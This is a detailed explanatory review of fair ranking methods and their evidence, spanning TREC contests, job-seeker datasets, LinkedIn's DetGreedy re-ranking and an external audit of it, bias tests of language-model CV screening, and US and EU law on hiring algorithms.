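*Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that one team submitted the five fairest of the 23 re-ranking entries, with losses between 0.43 and 0.44. The team's method varied the order at random. An entry called Deltr-gammas, presumably based on DELTR, came last with a loss of 1.07. This is weak evidence against DELTR, which normally produces a fixed order, because the contest averaged exposure over 100 rankings and compared it with a target based on shuffling equally relevant papers.

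The 2021 and 2022 contests were about helping Wikipedia editors find articles to improve. Nobody knows what share of attention each group of articles should get, so the organisers chose a compromise. For 2021, they averaged the make-up of the relevant articles with the world's population by continent and with near-equal shares for men and women. One task required a single list for each topic, and the other required 100 lists.

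One team entered fairness methods as well as a run that, judging by its name, ranked by relevance alone. The figures come from *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* and *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (both Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | Measure | Relevance run | Same team's fairness runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, one list | Usefulness × fairness (higher is better) | 0.137 | 0.146 to 0.176 |
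| 2021, 100 lists | Expected exposure loss (lower is better) | 15.7 | 27.1 to 28.8 |
| 2022, 100 lists | Expected exposure loss (lower is better) | 2.2 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

For single lists in 2021, the best fairness method raised the fairness score from 0.66 to 0.83 and hardly changed usefulness. When the team produced 100 lists, its fairness methods spread exposure more evenly but gave much less of it to the groups that should have had it, so they scored worse overall than the relevance run. They scored better than the relevance run a year later, but the size of the differences can't be compared between the two years because the organisers had changed the groups.

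In the 2022 single-list task, a run that ranked articles only by relevance tied for the highest fairness score among 27 entries. One possible reason is that the organisers combined so many traits, including occupation and the first letter of the title, that there were more than 11 million possible groups, too many for a list of 500 articles to represent. On the combined measure of usefulness and fairness, the same run tied for second place when all traits were included, but tied for 13th when sex was the only trait.

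The contests also used very different attention curves. The 2019 curve gave second place half as much attention as first if the first paper was irrelevant, and 15% as much if it was relevant. The 2021 and 2022 curves gave the first two places equal attention. None of these curves was based on observing the people who would use the lists.

### Three methods on two sets of job seekers

*A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2024) compares three methods that alter candidates' data before a ranking model learns from it. CIF-Rank is the causal method of Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich. Learning fair representations (LFR) replaces each person's data with a blend of typical profiles that hides group membership. iFair also uses typical profiles, but tries to give people with similar qualifications similar data, whatever their sex. The study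 also includes FA\*IR, with targets of 50% and 90%, for comparison.

They used XING profiles for 44 job titles and BIOS, a collection of online biographies from 28 occupations. For BIOS, they deliberately used a biased measure of merit, scoring people by how closely their biography matched the job title according to word2vec, a language model known to reproduce gender stereotypes. In the table, usefulness is discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places as a share of the best possible, and the percentages are the share of those places that went to the sex that was rarer in the occupation.

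| Method | XING usefulness | XING share | BIOS usefulness | BIOS share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.57 | 30% | 0.86 | 20% |
| CIF-Rank | 0.79 | 32% | 0.93 | 22% |
| LFR | 0.70 | 32% | 0.77 | 26% |
| iFair | 0.97 | 30% | 0.52 | 27% |
| FA\*IR, target 50% | 0.98 | 38% | 0.98 | 33% |
| FA\*IR, target 90% | 0.93 | 38% | 0.90 | 77% |

The three pre-processing methods ranked differently on the two datasets. On XING, iFair produced the most useful lists but did not help the rarer sex. On BIOS, it produced the least useful lists and helped the rarer sex most. Rus and colleagues conclude that the methods generalise well because they often increased diversity on both datasets, but the averages include many failures. On XING, CIF-Rank raised the rarer sex's share in 22 occupations and the more common sex's share in 17. In some of these 17, the training and test data were biased in opposite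 directions. Tests on random lists drawn from a single population would probably not have revealed this problem.

FA\*IR did best on both datasets, but the comparison is not quite even. FA\*IR uses each candidate's sex when it builds the list, while LFR and iFair do not. It also apparently re-ranked the original scores instead of the model's output, because its usefulness on XING was 0.98, while the uncorrected model's was only 0.57.

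The XING lists were also very short. The researchers tested on 40% of each set of 40 profiles, so each top ten was drawn from about 16 people. FA\*IR reached 38% with both targets, probably because it ran out of people of the rarer sex. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026) later extended pre-processing methods to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

### Evidence from classification

Researchers have tested fair classification on far more data than fair ranking. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a corpus of 44 datasets, and ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected traits. No method was consistently best, and many of the corrections changed the results by no more than 0.01. A method's performance depended partly on how easily the protected trait could be predicted from the other features. Simson and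 colleagues criticise the field's reliance on a few datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, and cite research that found contrived prediction tasks and severe coding mistakes in such data.

These results concern yes-or-no decisions, so they provide little evidence about how the methods order candidates. LFR, for instance, tended to do well in the FairGround tests, but Goethals and colleagues had found that it ordered women almost at random in two datasets. Measures based only on yes-or-no decisions would not detect this.

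In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used separate cut-offs for each group in eight evaluations. When the groups' selection rates were more than 20 percentage points apart, this method narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When they were less than 5 points apart, it widened the gap in 3 of 4. The second finding comes from only two sets of loan records, and one of the three increases was from 1.8 to 1.9 points.

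Four of the five failures in the first set of cases disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people. The measure compared the best-treated group with the worst-treated one, however small, and the COMPAS test data, for example, contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The fifth disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using data the model had not trained on. Small numbers are at least as much of a problem for rankings, where a list may contain only a few members of a group.

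### What synthetic data can repair

Researchers who simulate their data know everyone's true merit, so they can tell whether an intervention worsens a ranking or corrects it. But they may build a method's assumptions into the test. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) simulated 400 people in two equally skilled groups, with pairwise comparisons biased against one group, and tested several ways of turning the comparisons into a ranking. Fairness-Aware PageRank, which assumes that the groups are equal, made the fewest errors of those tested without re-ranking.

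A repeat of the test used 6,123 photographs, which online workers had compared in pairs, judging which person was older. Birth dates provided an estimate of the correct order. Here Fairness-Aware PageRank was less accurate than the other methods and increased the difference in errors between men and women. The workers underestimated women's ages by less than the simulation had assumed, and the women in the photographs were younger on average, so the difference the method corrected for was partly real.

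*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, published in November 2026 by staff of the freelancing platform Malt, describes a dataset that is closer to real hiring. A language model used patterns in 660,000 real profiles to write 4,019 freelancer profiles and 400 searches, half of them short queries and half project descriptions. A second model rated the relevance of each profile to each search, which produced about 1.6 million scores. The dataset also includes 669 "twins", copies of profiles with only the grammatical signs of sex changed.

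This design fixes several faults in older data. The searches belong to the profiles, every pair has a relevance score, and nobody has to guess a real person's sex. Because twins have the same qualifications, any difference in their ranks comes from the wording. Training on the synthetic data also raised a model's ranking quality on real searches from 0.42 to 0.54, compared with 0.57 after training on real data.

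The first tests compared 11 ranking models. In English and Dutch, switching the sex in a profile changed its rank by less than half a place on average. In French, the switch moved profiles by 525 places with one model, E5 (base), which nearly always favoured the masculine version. However, most of these moves were far below the places a recruiter would read. Arctic Embed (v2, l), which ranked profiles best for project descriptions, showed little preference for either sex, so usefulness and fairness did not always conflict.

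The relevance scores are the weakest part of the dataset. Three people checked 80 of the 1.6 million scores, and the model's scores matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's. This agreement shows that the scores are plausible but does not rule out a bias that the model and the people share. The profiles also cover mainly white-collar technology work in five European languages, and their vocabulary is less varied than that of real profiles.

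The twins test only one kind of discrimination. In English, they differ only in a few pronouns, so the stable rankings do not show whether the models respond to names or career breaks, which may also reveal a candidate's sex. The tests also compared ranking models without any fairness intervention, so they do not show whether a quota or a lottery would improve the lists.

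## Hiring systems in use: LinkedIn, language-model screening and the law

Test data cannot show what happens when recruiters work with a re-ranked list. The best public evidence on that comes from LinkedIn, which built the re-ranking algorithm DetGreedy into Recruiter, its search tool for employers. Outside researchers later audited the tool's results. There is less evidence on hiring tools that use language models. US and EU law limits how any of these systems may use a candidate's sex or race.

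### LinkedIn's own test

LinkedIn had to set a target share for each sex before it could run DetGreedy. A recruiter's search first retrieves everyone who meets its criteria, such as a job title, a skill and a city. Geyik and colleagues count all of these people as qualified and use the proportion of women among them as the target. If 30% of the matching candidates are women, the first 100 places should include at least 30 women. They regard this as equal opportunity, because a qualified woman then has the same chance of a high place as a qualified man. A target based on all candidates, qualified or not, would have been demographic parity. Their target also means that a recruiter who looks up the make-up of a talent pool, such as sales associates in Anchorage, finds the same proportions at the top of the search results.

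For three weeks in 2018, a random half of Recruiter users saw re-ranked results. The other half saw candidates in the order set by a model that predicted successful hires. The test covered hundreds of thousands of users.

| Measure | Score order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | baseline | within 1%, not significant |
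| Messages that candidates accepted | baseline | within 1%, not significant |

The MinSkew figures mean that, on average, the more under-represented sex had about 77% of its target share of the first 100 places under the old ranking and 99% under the new one. If the target for women were 40 places, their number would rise from about 31 to almost 40.

A search counted as representative only if neither sex fell below its minimum at any point in the list. This standard is so strict that if half of the qualified candidates were women and a coin toss decided each place, only 3% of lists would meet it over the first ten places. The old ranking met the standard in 33% of searches, but that is not evidence that it discriminated in the rest.

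LinkedIn released the new ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide because it had improved representation without measurable harm to the business. But the published results give only the total number of messages, so they do not show whether women received more of them. Recruiters could have sent the same number of messages to different people, or skipped the women who had moved up in the ranking.

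### Equal treatment and equity

LinkedIn later changed how it classified representative re-ranking. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into "equal AI treatment", the default standard for the company's models, and "product equity", which covers measures that aim for more equal results. It places representative re-ranking under product equity, alongside measures such as notices that tell recruiters when women are under-represented in a search, or an option to hide candidates' names and photographs.

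For a ranking, equal treatment means predictive parity, so men and women with the same score should be equally likely to achieve the outcome that the model predicts. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) explains why LinkedIn chose this standard. LinkedIn controls whom it shows and where, but not how recruiters and candidates respond. Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore argue that a measure of algorithmic bias should capture only the bias that the algorithm adds, and should not assume that all groups have the same qualifications or preferences.

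They illustrate the second point with an employer who hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of doing well. Of the people hired, 75% from one group succeed and 78% from the other, although both groups faced the same standard. The averages differ only because the second group has more very strong candidates. Comparing the weakest people hired reveals the standard, since they have a 60% chance of success in both groups. In a ranking, every difference in score can change someone's place, so they compare the outcomes of men and women at each score.

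A ranking can pass this test and still give women much less exposure. The six job seekers described earlier have accurate relevance figures, so their scores satisfy predictive parity, but sorting by those scores gives the women 45% less exposure than the men. A model can also pass while reproducing users' prejudices. If recruiters contact women less often than equally good men, a model that correctly predicts contacts can give women lower scores and still pass. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may preserve the status quo and call this a "conscious choice". They treat further measures as a matter of product equity, such as using 5% of sessions to show promising people about whom the model has too little data.

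They demonstrate equal treatment on People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests further profiles to someone who is looking at one. Women's profiles led to more connections than men's profiles with the same scores, so the model was underrating women. Before using gender to correct the scores, the team tried to close the gap without it:

| Correction | Remaining gap in predictive parity |
|---|---|
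| None | 13.3% |
| Many additional features, but not gender | 13.1% |
| Best selection of features without gender | 10.7% |
| Separate score adjustment for each gender | 0% |

In an online test, the gender-based adjustment reduced the gap and raised activity on the suggested profiles by 2%. The team also checked whether greater visibility had exposed women to unwanted contact. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer of them, although their reply rate to messages fell from 31.3% to 30.6%. Unlike a minimum share for women, this method moves women up only if outcomes show the model has underrated them.

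The 2023 paper does not make clear whether Recruiter still used DetGreedy. It refers to representative re-ranking as earlier work and as an example of what an equity strategy could include.

### The outside audit

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, examined LinkedIn's rankings of job candidates without the company's help or permission. They could not access the full version of Recruiter, so they used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York State and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches were for job titles such as "civil engineer", and the auditors recorded the first 200 results of each on five consecutive days. The other 38 used detailed requirements that a language model had taken from real job advertisements. Each of these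 returned at most 1,000 people, so the auditors could download the whole list. They also repeated many of these detailed searches over five days.

Sex labels inferred from first names matched manual checks of names and photographs for 95% of 5,700 profiles. Race was much harder to infer. The software's labels matched those of the human annotators only 65.5% of the time with four categories, and 72% with two, "non-Hispanic White" and "other".

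For 72 searches with enough usable data, the auditors estimated the average MinSkew at the end of each of the first four pages. The last column below shows the value a random order would produce if half of a large pool were women. It is negative because MinSkew is always the skew of whichever sex happens to fall short of its target.

| First places | Average MinSkew in the audit | Share of target for the worse-off sex | MinSkew of a random order |
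|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% | −0.19 |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% | −0.12 |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% | −0.09 |

The auditors compared these averages with the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported and found that all four were significantly worse. This is good evidence that the lists were less balanced than LinkedIn's 2018 lists, but it does not test for bias, because a random order would also fall well short of −0.011. If 20% of the pool were women, for example, a random order would produce a MinSkew of about −0.26 in the first 25 places.

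A better test for bias is to compare each sex with the random orders that the auditors generated from their own data. These are the average skews:

| Searches | Women, first 25 | Men, first 25 | Women, first 100 | Men, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | −0.253 | 0.012 | −0.104 | −0.046 |
| Detailed requirements | −0.144 | 0.040 | −0.090 | 0.002 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.064 | −0.072 | −0.037 |

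Women did worse on the first page than they would have under a random order, and men did better. By the fourth page, both sexes were much closer to what a random order would give. The pattern varied by occupation, with women under-represented at the top in searches for software developers and construction managers, and men under-represented at the top in searches for human resources managers and interior designers.

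The average gap was small in absolute terms. In the searches with detailed requirements, women's share of the first 25 places was 4.6 percentage points below their share of the pool, or about one fewer woman per page. Behzad and colleagues write that the gap nearly disappears by the third or fourth page. However, their averages for these searches show a gap of 5.3 points in the first 100 places, so it did not shrink in percentage points.

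For race, White candidates were under-represented near the top in some sets of searches, while other sets showed no clear pattern. The labels are too unreliable for the audit to establish whether LinkedIn's ranking treats racial groups differently.

### Why exact parity is impossible at the top

Part of any shortfall in the first few places is unavoidable, because the number of women must be whole. If 30% of the pool are women, their proportional share of the first five places is 1.5. One woman gives a skew of ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.41 and two give ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, so no list can have a skew of zero in its first five places.

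The auditors corrected for this by subtracting the smallest possible deviation, here 0.29, from the size of the observed skew. A list with one woman in the first five then has a corrected skew of −0.12. Women were still under-represented at the top after this correction.

DetGreedy would not prevent such a result in the first few places, because it rounds its minimums down. With a target of 30%, it requires no women in the first three places and one in the first five. If men tend to have slightly higher scores, women will often get only the minimum. But rounding matters less further down the list. In the first 25 places, the rule would require seven women instead of 7.5, a skew of only −0.07. Rounding therefore cannot explain most of the −0.36 skew that the auditors found there, unless women or men were very rare in many of the searches.

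### Who stays in the list

The auditors also measured churn, the fraction of a group's members in the first k places who are no longer there on a later day. In the searches with detailed requirements, 45% of the women on the first page were gone from it a day later, compared with 38% of the men. In a statistical model covering all the suitable searches, churn was 7 percentage points higher for women than for men in the first 25 places and 4 points higher in the first 50. The difference was not significant for the first 75 or 100.

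This matters to a candidate because a recruiter who returns to a search the next day may not find her again. It does not necessarily reduce the number of women shown, since other women may take the vacant places. The auditors could not tell whether people dropped out because they had found a job or because LinkedIn was showing the recruiter different candidates. Women may also have been nearer the bottom of the first page, where a small change in rank is enough to push someone off it.

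### How both sets of results can be true

| | LinkedIn's test | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks in 2018 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Product | Recruiter | Recruiter Lite |
| Searches | Real recruiters' searches | 78 searches chosen by the auditors |
| Target | Share of all matching candidates | Mainly the share of the candidates the auditors could see |
| Sex | LinkedIn's own labels | Inferred from first names |
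| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 before, −0.011 after | −0.213 |

The audit's figure is closer to LinkedIn's result without DetGreedy than with it. If LinkedIn had applied DetGreedy to the same pools and labels the auditors used, a list with 40% women would have had at least 40 women in the first 100 places, and its MinSkew could hardly have been below −0.02. So LinkedIn must have changed or dropped the rule, or applied it to different pools or labels.

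A difference between LinkedIn's pool and the auditors' could have a large effect on the measured skew. Suppose LinkedIn calculated its target from a pool that was 30% women, but the list it returned was 40% women. Thirty women in the first 100 places would meet LinkedIn's target exactly, but the auditors would record a skew of −0.29. Recruiter Lite makes such differences more likely because it hides the details of people more than three steps away in the user's network. For the job titles, the auditors also saw only the first 200 results, so they had to estimate the pool from those or from national employment statistics.

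Wrong labels probably explain less. If one label in 20 is wrong at random, the count of women in the first 100 places will typically be off by about two. The effect could be larger if errors were more common among high-ranking people or in particular occupations.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings for demographic balance, because the disparities fade further down the list. This is weak evidence, since in any order a group's share of the list approaches its share of the pool further down and equals it at the last place. Six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people, so much of the convergence was bound to happen. Behzad and colleagues also cite noticeable rises and falls in skew at the ends of pages, which could be a sign of page-by-page adjustment.

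An outside audit cannot settle the matter. The auditors wanted to add invented profiles that differed only in the candidate's sex, but LinkedIn's spam and identity checks made this impractical. Their searches may also differ from those of real recruiters, who refine a search after seeing the first results. The auditors ask LinkedIn to document its current ranking rules, give researchers access to the search system and to privacy-protected demographic data, and allow test profiles that real recruiters never see.

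### Rankers built on language models

Many hiring tools now use language models to read CVs. Researchers can audit these models by submitting the same CV thousands of times and changing only the name. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash this way. The Google model is in use on Malt, the freelancing platform where they work. They generated 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining every level of experience, skill, price and reputation with European male, European female and Arabic male names. The model then rated each profile from 0 to 10 for 16 projects, for a total of 172,800 profile-project pairs.

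| Change from the strongest profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Unrelated skills | −0.7 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic name | +0.001 |

The average effects of the names were not statistically significant, but the near-zero average for Arabic names combines differences that partly cancel out. An otherwise ideal candidate scored 0.026 points lower with an Arabic name than with a European one. Too little experience lowered scores by 0.071 points less for candidates with Arabic names than for those with European names, while having no history on the platform lowered them by 0.068 points more. A newcomer to the platform with an Arabic name would therefore score about 0.09 points below an otherwise identical candidate with a European name. When the researchers repeated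 the test with search-engine content writers instead of developers, female names lowered the average score significantly.

A very small difference in scores can matter once a list is sorted. An average loss of 0.026 points could mean that about one profile in 20 loses half a point. Most candidates would see no change, but some would drop below everyone they had been tied with.

Hoffmann and colleagues also asked the model to rank three profiles at a time. Names then had more influence relative to the other features, and experience and reputation had less. They suggest that when candidates are similar, the model uses minor details to separate them. They describe this analysis as preliminary, and their printed instructions for the ranking task ask for a score rather than a ranking, so it is unclear exactly what the model did. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that scores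 candidates fairly will also rank them fairly.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, propose a routine test that a company could run whenever it retrains its ranker. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models write CVs without any sign of identity and then produce versions that signal a trait such as sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. An embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers, ranks the CVs by their similarity to the job description. A worked example with five jobs, 100 candidates and nine altered versions of each CV had these results:

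| Measure | Range over the nine versions |
|---|---|
| Average change in similarity score | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| Average change in rank, out of 100 | 4.3 to 5.3 places |
| Candidates who entered or left the top ten | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Original top ten who stayed there | 84% to 92% |

Under the method's own thresholds, 86 of its 90 checks passed and the other four produced a warning. But the percentages in the third row are low partly because the measure divides by all 100 candidates, most of whom are never near the top ten. In the worst case, 16% of the people in the original top ten lost their place.

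These figures also provide little evidence about discrimination. All the altered CVs were ranked against one another, so as many people entered the top ten as left it. When every CV signals an older person, the ranking can show that rewriting the CVs changes their order, but not whether older people lose places to younger ones. Testing for a disadvantage would require altering one candidate's CV at a time and leaving the competitors' CVs unchanged. Yashwant and colleagues present their results as an illustration, not as an assessment of any system in use. They also cite earlier studies in which language models reproduced gender and race disparities when screening CVs.

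Language models that read several CVs at once can also be influenced by their order. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, cite research in which models were more likely to recommend a relevant item when it appeared early in their instructions than when it appeared at the end. People have a similar position bias when they read a ranked list, but the model's bias affects how the list is made. If an older system has already sorted the CVs with men first, the language model could rank some men higher just because their CVs came first. One simple remedy is to run the model several times with the CVs in different random orders and combine the results.

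None of these three studies applied a minimum share or an exposure lottery to a language model's ranking. This is possible in principle, but DetGreedy compares scores between groups, so it would be sensitive to the small, uneven effects of names that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

### Selection rates in American law

Under American employment law, whether a hiring procedure is legal depends partly on its results. The 80% rule of thumb for selection rates mentioned earlier, or four-fifths rule, comes from federal guidelines of 1978. Yashwant and colleagues give the example of an employer that selects 30% of one group and 20% of another. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

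Among the eight university applicants, the score order gives interviews to 25% of the women and 75% of the men, a ratio of 0.33. The alternating order has a ratio of 1. Replacing one person moves the result from a clear failure to a perfect score, so the rule is unreliable for short lists. The result also depends on how many people the officer interviews. With six interviews, the score order would select three men and three women and pass.

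The ratio shows a larger gap than the skew of the worse-off group suggests. If women are 40% of a pool and have a skew of −0.213, the audit's average for 100 places, they get about 32 places instead of 40, and men get 68 instead of 60. Women's chance of a place is then 72% of men's, below the four-fifths threshold. But appearing on the first four pages of a search is not the same as being selected for a job, and Behzad and colleagues note that how hiring law applies to such digital systems is still uncertain.

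New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and compares these shares, but the law sets no minimum ratio between them.

The median is a poor place to check a ranking for bias, because the gap between groups can be much wider at the top. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. Among the top 2% or so, the ratio is only 0.62. An audit at the median could therefore look reassuring even though the lower-scoring group is underrepresented among the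 top candidates, whom recruiters actually see.

### Reordering people by sex or race

US law limits how an employer can close such a gap. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For a hiring test, this appears to rule out matching men's and women's scores by their rank within each group, or dividing one group's scores by an estimated markdown. It is less clear whether a recruiter's search results count as such a test, and therefore whether the ban covers DetGreedy.

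Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write that there is no clear legal path for corrections that use demographic data, so LinkedIn's engineers first look for the cause of a gap and then try to close it without such data. They use the data only as a last resort, if the expected benefits clearly outweigh the risks. As the People Also Viewed case shows, the methods that avoid demographic data may achieve very little.

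The law is also unsettled on who is responsible when software screens people out. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday itself, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Behzad and colleagues listed the case as ongoing in November 2025. If the agency theory succeeds, companies that sell ranking software could be liable for its effects on candidates, even though their customers make the hiring decisions.

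### Monitoring without seeing the data in the EU

In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) explain why it can be hard to measure a disparity legally in the European Union. The AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to watch for discriminatory results after release. However, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits companies from processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting bias, but only during development, according to He and colleagues. A company could ask candidates for consent, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can give it freely.

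Their solution is to have an independent third party ask for the data only after candidates know the result of their application, so nobody has to fear that refusing will cost them the job. The third party and the hiring platform then jointly calculate fairness measures using multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that reveal the result of a calculation but not the individual inputs. In a simple version, a candidate's answer of 1 for "yes" could be split into two random-looking numbers that add up to 1, such as 58 and −57. Each party holds one of them and learns nothing from it. Each then adds up its numbers for everyone on the shortlist, and only the sum of the two totals shows how many people answered "yes".

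The team, which included staff of the job site InfoJobs, tested the method on a European employment platform with more than 10 million candidates. They warn that few candidates may be willing to share sensitive data, and that those who do may not be typical. The figures for a single vacancy would then be unreliable, so the system has to show users how many candidates each figure is based on.

EU courts judge discrimination case by case, so they can object to a hiring system even if it meets a fairness measure. They can also accept a system that puts a group at a disadvantage if the employer has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means.

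The method also cannot be used to enforce a minimum share, because DetGreedy has to know each person's group when it builds the list, and multi-party computation conceals that information. An employer could learn that its ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, but would have to correct this without knowing which candidates belong to that minority. Sex and age are not among the regulation's sensitive categories, so a rule to balance men and women faces fewer restrictions under data protection law, although it must still comply with discrimination law.
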